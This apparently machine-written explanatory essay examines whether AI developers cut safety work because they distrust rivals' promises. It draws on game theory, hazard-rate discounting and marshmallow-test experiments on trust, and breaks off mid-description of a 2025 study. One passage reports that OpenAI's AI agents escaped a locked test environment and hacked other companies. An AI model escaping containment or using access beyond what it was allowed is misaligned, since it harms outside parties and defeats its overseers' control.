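# Unreliable commitments as a reason AI developers discount long-term safety

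## The claim and the ideas behind it

Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all do some work to keep their systems from causing serious harm, but they all sometimes cut that work short or put it off. The usual explanations are greed and short-sightedness, but another is that a developer has little reason to make sacrifices for long-term safety when the benefit depends on promises it cannot rely on. This idea comes from a finding in psychology that children wait less time for a promised treat if the adult promising it has already let them down.

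Set out in full, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. Safety work costs a developer speed now.
2. Much of its benefit arrives later, and only if others also hold back.
3. The developer doubts that they will.
4. The developer therefore gives the later benefit little weight, and cuts or postpones the work.

"The developer" is shorthand for the executives and directors who decide, since a company has no beliefs apart from theirs.

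*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives the standard account of what a developer gives up for safety. A careful developer pays for testing, cleaner data and research into a system's social effects, and must sometimes delay a release or abandon a project. These sacrifices hurt most where being first brings a large advantage, because the first company can lock in customers and secure scarce chips and researchers. Askell and her co-authors conceded that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can build on the leader's research. If so, developers have less reason to hurry and give up less for safety. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives another reason to doubt that safety always slows developers down. He notes that progress on alignment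 (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) has generally been tied to progress in capability. Training models on human feedback, for instance, was also key to making the early AI assistants. The claim therefore applies mainly to safety work that does cause delay, such as long tests before release or a halt to training.

The benefits are mixed too. Customers may pay more for a dependable product, and a company that avoids accidents avoids lawsuits, whatever its rivals do. But for catastrophic risks, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing them, says the overall danger depends on several developers at once. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while the rest continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A developer that accepts this reasoning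 can bear the full burden of a pause and get little benefit from it.

### The terms in an everyday case

Two people fish the same lake. If both throw back the young fish this summer, both will catch far more next summer. Throwing them back is delay of gratification, which means giving up a smaller reward now for a larger one later.

Discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit now. Suppose two fishers have promised each other to throw back some of their catch so that there will be more fish next summer. One of them might discount next summer's catch because she wants a big dinner tonight. Or she might be patient but expect the other to net whatever she throws back. In that case she discounts because she has a low estimate of his reliability, the probability that he will do as he promised. An observer would see her keep the same full bucket of fish for either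 reason, and this is the main difficulty in testing the claim about AI developers.

Suppose the man calls across the water that he will throw his young fish back too. That is cheap talk, a statement he can make and go back on without losing anything. If he sells his fine-meshed net and keeps only one that lets the young fish through, he has made a credible commitment, one she can believe because breaking it would now be difficult or impossible. Selling the net is his commitment device. If he then borrows another fine-meshed net and comes back at night, he defects, which means he acts to benefit himself at her expense.

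An AI developer defects when it cuts safety work to go faster. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate by keeping to an acceptable level of safety while still competing over research and products.

### Whose promises matter

In a 2018 promise quoted by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI told rival companies that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work. A smaller lab that slowed down because of this promise would have been trusting OpenAI's later judgement, since OpenAI would have to decide whether the lab fitted the description.

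Governments matter because they can bind every company at once. A developer may accept a costly precaution if it expects the law to impose the same one on its rivals later. When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in September 2023, it hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time models needed protections that no company could provide alone. When it announced the third version, Anthropic (2026) reported that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly" and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Although no promise was broken, the disappointment gives a company similar grounds for expecting little next time. Governments have the same doubt about one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

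The developer's own future management is easier to overlook. A company that gives up part of its lead today to have time for safety work later depends on its future managers to use the time that way. Under the first version of Anthropic's policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a policy under which it no longer commits to meeting the full industry-wide standard alone. A personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The post also grants that people could easily have got the impression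 that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". An employee who took the 2023 pause commitment for a fixed rule was relying on future managers who were free to change it.

### When trust can help

Whether a reliable promise would change anything depends on what each side wants. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have names for the main possibilities.

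In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for testifying against the other. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both testify, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Even a suspect who knows for certain that the other will stay silent gets a shorter sentence by testifying.

In the assurance game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts. Either could leave to catch a passing hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, and will leave only if he expects the other to leave. The hunt therefore fails only if the hunters doubt each other, and a promise they can believe removes that doubt.

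From outside, deadlock looks much the same as a failure of trust. Two states hold talks on disarmament, although each would rather both stay armed than both disarm. The talks fail and each side blames the other's bad faith, but they would have failed even if the two states had trusted each other completely.

The claim about AI developers fits the assurance game, or stag hunt, best. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would cut safety even if it trusted its rivals completely. Askell and colleagues note that repeated play can make the dilemma more like a stag hunt, because players can retaliate against defection and reward cooperation. If the labs are in a deadlock game, their rivals' unreliability does not explain why they discount safety.

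Press accounts usually describe the race between AI labs as a prisoner's dilemma, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* did after the World Economic Forum's meeting at Davos in January 2026. The article's best evidence also fits a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so." A lab leader in a stag hunt would say this, but one in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because he would want the other labs to stop. His answer therefore doesn't settle which game the labs are in. Even in a stag hunt, how much trust a lab needs before it will cooperate depends on the payoffs, which the press accounts leave out.

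### Two senses of "rational"

A choice can be called rational if it is the best one open to a single actor, given what that actor believes. Askell and colleagues use the word this way. For them, cooperating is rational for a company when it expects to do better by cooperating than by defecting, after allowing for the chance that others will defect. People also call a result rational when it is good for everyone concerned. The two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma choose rationally in the first sense but reach a result that neither wanted.

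The claim uses only the first sense. A developer that cuts safety work because it distrusts its rivals may be responding sensibly to its situation while making the world more dangerous. The claim also doesn't require the developer's beliefs about its rivals to be true. A lab that wrongly thinks its rivals are reckless may speed up, and rivals who see this then have new grounds for distrust.

The two senses differ widely in a model by the economists and political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety while they race to AGI. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative, because dropping out would not protect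 them from a catastrophe and staying in gives them a chance of winning. The result depends on the assumption that coming first is worth an enormous amount, an assumption Askell and her co-authors were unsure of.

### How developers describe their own position

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is the fullest statement of the claim by a developer. The company wrote that a slowdown would probably be good if it gave society more time to deal with the technology. One lab could pause at once, but that would mostly change which company was in front. A wider pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to check that the others had stopped, which is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. "The incentive to defect quietly is enormous," Anthropic added, since whoever carried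 on could inherit the lead. The company expected that it would slow down or pause if good means of checking existed and other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

This includes almost every step of the argument, but it leaves unclear which game the companies are in. It is an assurance game if a company would slow down once it was sure the others would too. If a company would have an enormous incentive to cheat while the others paused, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, and would need a constraint on itself as well as on them.

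Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly distrusts foreign governments. In the World Economic Forum transcript of his conversation with Hassabis at Davos, he says that the labs cannot slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" are building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them is very hard to reach. He says that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work that out. On this account, a foreign government and the projects under it are unreliable, while a rival like Hassabis is fairly trustworthy. The *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) statement, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes the pressure more broadly, as applying to every company and every country.

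Such statements show that people inside the labs think in these terms, or at least find it useful to say so. But readers can't tell from them whether a company sincerely wants to slow down or wants an excuse to carry on, because it would publish them in either case.

### What would count for and against the claim

Developers' conduct is better evidence, especially when the reliability of other people's promises changes and little else does. If the claim is right, developers should put more into safety as those promises become easier to believe. The model described by UChicago News likewise predicts that if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course, its competitors will slow down too. Anthropic's own policy includes something like a test. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained,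 it will delay its own development as needed until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. If Anthropic gets that evidence and does not make a needed delay, then distrust of its competitors was not the reason it discounted safety.

One small episode points in the claim's favour. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But giving evaluators desks and laptops costs far less than delaying a model.

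Lobbying against regulation can be evidence against the claim. A company held back only by distrust should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, though it might fairly object to a rule that was badly drafted or covered only one state. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, as Axios reported. Money is another possible explanation. Dawn mentioned Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge alongside its $965 billion valuation and its confidential filing to sell shares to the public. A company with that much at stake might have retreated even if it had trusted every competitor.

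Some apparent tests fit more than one explanation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday in September, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suit the companies. A refusal would fit Sacks's explanation, but it would fit distrust equally well, because a lab that doubts its rivals will not want to go first.

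A lab's decision to slow down alone is better evidence of how much distrust matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. No rival had promised anything in return. Distrust therefore does not govern every safety decision, but this pause dealt with a danger from OpenAI's own systems, and its benefit was immediate and did not depend on what other labs did. It is harder for a lab to give up speed for a benefit that is distant and shared. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on the labs to agree on limits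 to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up. If rivals accept and keep to such limits, OpenAI will no longer be able to cite their unreliability as a reason for exceeding the limits.

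## How doubt about a promise becomes a discount on the future

Suppose an adult offers a child a trade. She hands back the one treat she has now, and he brings her two tomorrow. If p is her estimate of the chance that he will do it, the trade is worth 2p treats to her on average, which beats the treat in her hand only if p is more than one half. In general, delay of gratification pays when

p × later reward > present reward.

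Waiting for a promised reward is worthwhile if p, the probability that the promise is kept, is greater than the present reward divided by the later one. Giving up four treats now for five later makes sense only if the person promising them delivers more than 80% of the time. If the offer is ten treats later for one now, the threshold falls to 10%, so it is worth taking even from someone who delivers only 15% of the time.

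This trade is harsher than the usual marshmallow test, where the first treat stays on the table and a child who waits in vain loses only time. It is also closer to a developer's position, because a lab that gives up part of its lead cannot take it back when a rival breaks an agreement.

The rule also weakens the claim about AI developers. When a safety benefit is much larger than the sacrifice it requires, even a low probability of getting the benefit justifies the sacrifice. A lab that values joint restraint at twenty times its own sacrifice should hold back at any p above 5%. Distrust can therefore explain a cut in safety work only if the lab thinks its rivals are very unreliable or values joint restraint less than in this example.

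### How a record changes the estimate

The child's estimate should depend on what the adult has done before. One simple rule is

p = (kept + 2) / (kept + broken + 3),

where "kept" and "broken" count his past promises to her.

| Record so far | p | Give up one treat for two later? |
|---|---|---|
| No promises yet | 0.67 | Yes |
| One broken | 0.50 | Makes no difference |
| Two broken | 0.40 | No |
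| Two broken, then two kept | 0.57 | Yes |
| Two kept | 0.80 | Yes |

The rule is a case of Bayesian updating, which means starting with a belief and shifting it towards the possibilities that best predicted what happened. The child starts by considering every level of reliability from 0 to 1 and giving more weight to the higher ones. Each kept promise shifts weight towards the higher levels, and each broken one shifts it towards the lower levels. p is the weighted average of all the levels.

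The 2 and the 3 are assumptions, equivalent to the child having already seen this adult keep two promises and break one. Another child might start as if she had seen him keep twenty and break ten. Her first estimate would also be 0.67, but two broken promises would lower it only to 0.63, and she would still take the trade. Both children have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. AI companies make few large promises, so an observer's view of them depends heavily on the observer's starting assumptions.

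The rule also treats the adult's reliability as fixed and counts a forgotten sticker the same as a forgotten dinner. Learning is much faster under other assumptions. *Diminishing Impatience*, by the economist Yoram Halevy (2005), gives an example with only two types of promise, those that people keep and those that they don't. In that example, one delivery shows which type a promise was and removes all doubt about it.

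### Adding time

A promise that runs for three years can fail in any of them. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a promised benefit is lost before it arrives. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain it with a blackbird waiting beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows, which don't care about ripeness, may come first and eat everything. If the crows are equally likely to arrive at any moment, with a constant hazard rate r, then berries worth V that will ripen after a time T are worth

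V × e^(−rT)

to the blackbird now. This is also the standard formula for a patient or impatient person who discounts at a constant rate r. A bird with no preference at all for eating early should behave as if it had one. Lenders apply the same reasoning to people. As Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, point out, a creditor ought to charge interest in line with the borrower's chance of default per unit of time.

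Suppose, for illustration, that a safety benefit will arrive in three years if an agreement between labs lasts that long. A developer discounts the future at 10% a year out of impatience, and sees a 30% chance each year that rivals will break the agreement and destroy the benefit. Each year of waiting divides the benefit's value by 1.1 for impatience and multiplies it by 0.7 for doubt, so after three years the benefit keeps (0.7 / 1.1)³ of its value, or about 26%. If the developer trusted its rivals completely, the benefit would keep about 75%. Doubt therefore has the same effect here as raising a fully trusting developer's discount rate from 10% to about 57% a year, since 1.1 / 0.7 is about 1.57.

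A 30% yearly hazard can arise even when each rival is unlikely to defect. If five rivals each have an independent 7% chance of defecting in a given year, the chance that at least one defects is about 30%. However, the example assumes that a breach destroys the entire benefit. If half of the benefit would arrive whatever the rivals did, the whole would keep about 50% of its value.

The crows in this model ignore the blackbird, but rival labs watch each other. One lab's decision to hold back may make the others more or less likely to do so, so modelling their choices requires game theory, not just the arithmetic of waiting. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) compare theories of waiting from biology, psychology, economics and machine learning, and consider the hazard of losing a reward the most important source of discounting. But their own model has only one decision-maker, and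 they note that researchers in all these fields have rarely modelled the hazards that come from other people's actions.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

A developer will rarely know how likely its rivals are to break an agreement. Suppose it thinks a rival is equally likely to be reliable, with a 10% chance of defecting each year, or unreliable, with a 50% chance. The average chance of defection in the first year is then 30%. If the agreement is still intact after three years, the rival is probably reliable, since an unreliable one had only a one-in-eight chance of keeping it that long. The developer should now estimate the chance of defection in the next year at about 16%.

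The same reasoning applies before any time has passed. The agreement has a 43% chance of lasting three years, compared with 34% when the hazard rate is known to be 30%. Uncertainty about the hazard rate therefore makes the distant future worth more, if the average rate stays the same.

Peter Sozou worked this out in 1998 for a decision-maker who considers every possible hazard rate. As Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, restate his argument, each hazard rate has its own survival curve, and the decision-maker averages the curves, giving each the weight of her belief in that rate. If she thinks low rates likelier than high ones in a particular way (an exponential distribution with mean k), the chance that a promised reward survives for a time t is

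1 / (1 + kt).

This is hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay that begins now reduces a reward's value more than the same delay beginning later. Psychologists had already found that this pattern fits the choices of people and animals. Many economists read it as a sign of inconsistent preferences, but in Sozou's account it comes from doubt alone.

In one of Halevy's examples, a person chooses between $100 now and $110 in a year, and then between $100 in ten years and $110 in eleven. Suppose she has no impatience but follows Sozou's formula with k at 0.3 a year. The promise of $110 in a year is worth only about $85 to her, so she takes the $100 now. In the second choice, the $100 is worth $25.00 and the $110 is worth $25.58, so she chooses to wait, because if ten years pass without a breach she will have good reason to trust the eleventh. With a known and constant hazard rate, she would have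 made the same choice both times, because she would have learned nothing from the years without a breach.

Doubt about an agreement between labs should be greatest at the beginning. It should fade if the agreement lasts, but only if a breach would be visible. Ten years without a reported violation are poor evidence of good faith if the labs could have trained models in secret.

### Changing course partway

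Dasgupta and Maskin objected to using Sozou's model as a general explanation of impatience, because people often change their minds as a date comes closer. In February, most would rather do a seven-hour tax return on 1 April than an eight-hour one on 15 April, but when 1 April arrives they put it off. Sozou's model implies that they should instead be even more determined to do it, because the task hasn't disappeared by the end of March and so should seem less likely to disappear in the next two weeks. His model explains why people choose differently between near and distant pairs of rewards, but not why they abandon a choice already made.

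Dasgupta and Maskin derive this kind of reversal from doubt about when a reward will come. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, though either crop might ripen early. As days pass and neither does, an early meal becomes less likely, which lowers the expected value of the blackberries more because they are worth more.

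As a made-up example of the switch, suppose the raspberries are worth 10 and due in ten days, and the blackberries are worth 13 and due in twenty. The crows have a hazard rate of 0.1 a day, and at the start each crop has a 4% chance of ripening on any given day before it is due. The blackberries are then worth 4.8 to the bird and the raspberries 4.7, so it watches the blackberries. After five days with no ripe fruit and no crows, the blackberries are worth 5.8 and the raspberries 6.5, so the bird should switch if it can choose again.

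The bird would have been wrong to stop itself from switching, and its switch wasn't a failure of resolve. But the urge to switch is a mistake when early delivery is impossible, as it was in laboratory experiments where pigeons chose between a small amount of food soon and more food later. Many of the pigeons that kept giving in to the urge learned to peck a key that removed the option, which in effect committed them to waiting.

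McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, apply a similar idea to people who start waiting for a larger reward and then give up. They argue that when the length of the wait is uncertain, giving up can come from stable preferences and accurate judgement, even though it looks like weakness of will because the person could have taken the smaller reward at the start.

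Suppose the child thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the adult who left the room will return at some point in the next five minutes, and a one-in-five chance that something has come up and he will take an hour. On average she expects to wait 14 minutes, and she is willing to wait that long for a second treat. When five minutes have gone by without him, she knows that something has come up and that 55 minutes remain, so she eats the first treat. Her patience and her trust in the adult have not changed since she sat down, and he may well still bring the second treat when the hour is up.

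A developer might hold back until governments pass a safety law. If it expected the law within two years and three have passed, it may reasonably expect a longer wait from now than it did at the start. An outsider who sees the developer give up can't tell from that alone whether it lost patience or learned something. The economists Strack and Taubinsky find that inconsistent preferences are easier to detect if we know how much a person would pay for each option both before and after a change of plan. This works only if what the person learned in between didn't change how much she values money.

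### Telling distrust from impatience

The two developers in the three-year example would accept and refuse exactly the same three-year projects, so they are as hard to tell apart as an impatient fisher and a distrustful one. Halevy points out that, in general, an outside observer sees only the total rate at which someone discounts later rewards, which is the sum of a preference for the present and the hazard rate. Economists call this an identification problem. A record of a company's choices, however long, cannot solve it if nothing else varied.

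Other causes can also make a lab appear to discount the future. Tannira and Bettencourt show that a reward that grows slowly with waiting produces the same choices as a high discount rate. A lab might trust its rivals, care about the distant future, and still cut a safety project because it expects the research to achieve little.

People may also dislike uncertainty for its own sake. In experiments, Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, found a stronger preference for certainty than standard theory allows. Since a present reward is certain and a promised one is not, someone with this preference may refuse a promise that passes the threshold p × later reward > present reward, and so look more distrustful than she is.

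Some evidence suggests that doubt accounts for part of ordinary impatience. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* (Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies in which people who were more doubtful that a delayed reward would be paid as promised also discounted it more. But this correlation could arise because impatient people are also pessimistic. It is also unsafe to attribute the whole discount to one hazard. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, the risk of dying before a reward arrives predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times too small, though biologists once hoped it would explain why people and animals are impatient.

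One way to separate doubt about payment from dislike of waiting is to ask people about each. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, a 2007 test of Sozou's theory, treats a person's estimate of the chance of payment at each delay as a separate quantity. Asking is less useful with companies, which have reasons to blame their rivals whatever they believe.

A better way is to vary the uncertainty while holding the delay and the expected reward fixed. In an experiment by Story and colleagues, 20 people played farmers who sold wheat, chicken and beans. They first watched weekly prices and learned that one product's underlying price was steady while the other two drifted at random, one much more than the other. They then named the lowest fixed price they would accept immediately instead of selling on the market up to 18 "weeks" later. The weeks existed only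 in the game, and everyone received any bonus on the same day, so impatience for money could not explain a difference between products. The players still discounted future sales more steeply when the price was more volatile. The researchers found the same effect with real delays of up to four months. However, they varied uncertainty about the size of a reward, which is a different kind of risk from a broken promise.

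To test for distrust, a researcher must vary how reliable the person making the promise is. This is easy with children because an adult can break small promises before the marshmallow test, as in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* (2018). Researchers cannot do the same with rival AI labs, because they cannot randomly assign labs to keep or break their promises.

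Comparing two projects within one company comes closest to separating distrust from impatience. Imagine two safety projects that cost the same and would bring the company the same benefit in three years. One makes the company's own product more dependable and brings that benefit whatever its rivals do, while the other brings it only if they hold back too. A company that is merely impatient, with a discount rate of 57%, values both projects at 26% of their full benefit and is equally ready to cut either. The distrustful company values the product project at 75% and the shared one at 26%, so it cuts the shared one first. The comparison works only if both projects would benefit the company equally. Otherwise, a company that cared nothing for the public would also cut the shared project first, however much it trusted its rivals.

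## What experiments on waiting and trust found

The standard test of waiting in children comes from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who began using it at Stanford University in the late 1960s. An adult shows a child a smaller treat and a larger one, such as one marshmallow and two, and leaves the room. The child gets the two marshmallows if she waits until the adult comes back. She can ring a bell to bring the adult back early, but then she gets only one (Collins, 2018, *The marshmallow test held up OK*). Mischel's team recorded how long each child waited, up to a limit of 15 or 20 minutes.

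Many psychologists treated how long a child waited before eating the marshmallow as a measure of self-control. Celeste Kidd began to doubt this while volunteering at a shelter for homeless families in California, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*. A small child there who got a treat risked losing it to a bigger child, and Kidd thought that all the children in the shelter would eat the marshmallow right away. She came to see eating right away as the sensible choice for children who were used to losing things.

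### Two promises kept or broken

In *Rational snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) tested the idea with 28 children aged from three and a half to nearly six. They randomly assigned 14 to a reliable adult and 14 to an unreliable one.

Each child began with an art project. The adult put out a jar of worn crayons and said that the child could use them now or wait while she fetched a brand-new set of art supplies. She returned after two and a half minutes, bringing the new supplies for children in the reliable group but nothing for those in the unreliable group. She apologised to the unreliable group, said she had made a mistake and helped the child open the jar. She then offered one small sticker now or several better ones later, and again she either brought the better ones or apologised. The researchers wanted every child to wait at this stage, so they sealed the jar tightly and glued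 the small sticker inside its packet.

The adult then put a marshmallow in front of the child and promised a second one if the first was still there when she returned. She did not say how long she would be. Children who had seen her keep both earlier promises waited an average of 12 minutes and 2 seconds before their first lick or bite, compared with 3 minutes and 2 seconds for those who had seen her break both. Nine of the 14 children in the reliable group waited the full 15 minutes, but only one of the 14 in the unreliable group did. If the adult's reliability made no difference, a gap in waiting times this large would occur in fewer than one in 2,000 such experiments.

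Kidd and her co-authors checked whether the broken promises had simply put the children in a bad mood. They measured how much the children smiled, fidgeted and seemed content in the first half-minute of the wait, and found no consistent difference between the groups. With so few children, though, they could have missed a small one.

The children in the unreliable group still waited three minutes on average, although a child who was sure that no second marshmallow was coming would have had no reason to wait. They may have thought that the adult could still keep her word this time, and lost hope as the minutes passed. Waiting and then giving up would fit the arithmetic of waits of unknown length, but it would also fit the ordinary idea that willpower runs out.

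Children of similar age in two of Mischel's experiments waited about six minutes, so Kidd and colleagues suggested that kept promises had doubled the usual wait and broken ones had halved it. But the children were tested decades apart under slightly different rules. For instance, Mischel's team trained children to expect the adult back when they rang the bell. Kidd's team skipped this training because it would have given the children extra evidence about the adult's reliability. Since every child in the 2013 experiment saw promises either kept or broken, the researchers could not tell how much of the nine-minute gap came from each.

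### Repeating the experiment

Annelise Pesch and Melissa Koenig used the same art project with 75 three- and four-year-olds in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers’ learning and practical decisions*. In one group of 25, the adult kept both promises, and 18 children (72%) waited the full 15 minutes without eating the marshmallow. In another group of 25, she told the children that she really wanted them to have the best supplies, but came back with only an apology. Ten of these children (40%) waited the full time. The average wait was about 12 minutes after kept promises and about 9 minutes after broken ones.

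Pesch and Koenig also tested 25 children with a selfish adult, who said she was keeping the best supplies for herself and then brought the child a different set. Only seven of these children (28%) waited the full time, and the average wait was under seven minutes. If children judged adults only by whether they brought something, they should have trusted this adult more than the one who came back with nothing. The difference between these seven children and the ten who waited the full time for that other adult could easily be chance, but both groups waited less than the children whose adult had kept her promises. Children seem to respond to what an adult intends as well as to what she delivers.

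Their loss of trust was specific. When the children later divided paper coins between the adult and a stranger, those she had let down gave her the larger share about half the time, compared with 72% for the others. But the children she had let down liked her no less than the others did, and were just as willing to ask her where an object was hidden and believe her answer.

The news site Silicon Canals describes another replication, which Moffett and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2020. They tested 60 children aged three to five in rooms at the children's own schools, whereas Kidd's team had used an unfamiliar laboratory. Children again waited longer for an adult who had kept her promises, but the effect was smaller than in Kidd's study and differed between boys and girls.

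### Seeing an adult lie to someone else

When an adult fails to bring new crayons, a child learns that the adult is unreliable, but she is also disappointed at not getting them, which may weaken her willpower even if her trust is intact. Michaelson and Munakata (2016), in *Trust matters*, avoided this problem by having children watch how an adult treated somebody else.

Laura Michaelson described the procedure in her master's thesis, for which she tested 28 children. As Michaelson (2013) explains in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, each child drew a picture alongside a friendly woman while the experimenter looked on. When the woman went out for a drink of water, the experimenter damaged her drawing. For half of the children, this was an accident, and the experimenter admitted it and apologised when the woman returned. For the other half, the experimenter tore the drawing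 on purpose and then denied it. Something similar happened to a clay bird. The experimenter then gave the child the marshmallow test.

In the final sample of 34 children, those who had seen the adult tell the truth waited 11.1 minutes on average, and ten of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Those who had seen her lie waited 6.4 minutes on average, and three of the 14 lasted. University of Colorado Boulder's *Trust in adults affects kids’ willingness to delay gratification* (2016) reports that children who had watched the dishonest adult gave up at nearly three times the rate of the others.

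The experimenter had not broken a promise to these children or taken anything from them, so disappointment over a missing reward cannot explain the difference. They apparently judged how she would treat them from how she treated another person. AI developers may likewise judge their rivals by whether they keep the promises they have made to governments and the public, as well as those they have made to other developers.

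It is less clear that the children's trust changed. An adult who tears up someone's drawing is unkind as well as dishonest, and a child might not want to wait for someone unkind. Michaelson tried to check this by having the children choose between the experimenter and another adult who had sat quietly in the room. When they chose someone to carry their artwork to their parents, eight of the 14 who had seen the experimenter lie picked her first, compared with ten of the 14 who had seen her tell the truth. When both adults needed the same ball to finish a game, three of the children who had seen the lie gave it to the experimenter first, compared with seven of those who had seen her tell the truth. Either difference could be due to chance. Michaelson also decided the final number of children after looking at results from the first 19, which can make a chance finding more likely.

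### How strong the effect looks now

| Experiment | Children compared | What the adult did | Average wait (minutes) | Lasted 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd and colleagues | 28 | Kept or broke two promises | 12.0 or 3.0 | 64% or 7% |
| Pesch and Koenig | 50 | Kept two promises, or broke them and apologised | 12.2 or 8.9 | 72% or 40% |
| Pesch and Koenig | 50 | Kept two promises, or saved the best for herself | 12.2 or 6.6 | 72% or 28% |
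| Michaelson (first 28 children) | 28 | Told the truth or lied to another adult | 11.1 or 6.4 | 71% or 21% |

The effect always runs in the same direction, but its size varies a lot. Richard Aslin, one of Kidd's co-authors, had expected a difference of "maybe a minute or so" and was astounded to find nine minutes. The University of Rochester said the results were strong enough that a larger sample was unnecessary. That is reasonable for showing that an effect exists, but not for measuring its size. With 14 children in each group, the true gap in the share who wait 15 minutes could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 77 percentage points. Striking results from small experiments also tend to be overestimates, because weaker results from the same experiments would often have gone unnoticed.

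When an apology followed the broken promise, Pesch and Koenig's data are consistent with a gap of about 5 to 54 percentage points in the share of children who lasted the full wait. This range overlaps with the one from Kidd's team, so the two studies may have measured the same effect. Across both studies, 27 of 39 children lasted after kept promises and 11 of 39 after broken ones. The true difference may be smaller, since Moffett's team also found a weaker effect than Kidd's. Together, the results suggest that broken promises do make young children less willing to wait, probably by a few minutes in a 15-minute test rather than nine.

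All these researchers worked at American universities, and the children in Pesch and Koenig's experiment came mostly from white families with middle or high incomes. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the children Kidd had in mind at the shelter. They measured the effect of a few minutes with one unfamiliar adult, while a child in an unstable home may have experienced years of broken promises.

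### When both children have to wait

In these experiments the child depends on an adult who has no marshmallow to resist, whereas an AI developer that holds back depends on rivals who are also tempted to go ahead. In the experiment closest to the developers' situation, two children play a small assurance game in which neither gets a second treat unless both wait.

*Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (Koomen, Waddington and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first experiment of this kind, which Koomen and other colleagues published in 2020. The participants were five- and six-year-olds in Germany and Kenya, who learned the rules only after going into separate rooms, so they could not make an agreement. In both countries, children waited more reliably when their rewards were linked than when each child took the usual test alone.

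This is a problem for a simple version of the claim about AI developers, because the children waited more when they had less reason to. In the usual test, a child who waits is certain to get the second treat if the adult keeps her word. With linked rewards, her partner must wait too. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of that, her own chance of getting the treat by waiting falls to 60%. Koomen and her co-authors think that children feel obligated to a partner who depends on them, and try harder as a result. Depending on someone else can evidently make people more patient, at least when they have no particular reason to distrust that person.

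The 2025 experiment varied what the partner said. The researchers tested 66 British five- and six-year-olds at home over video calls. Each child saw a recording of a boy with a cookie, presented as if it were live. The boy told half of the children, "I promise I won't eat this cookie," and the others, "I think I will eat this cookie." The experimenter then left for ten minutes, during which the child could not see or hear the boy.

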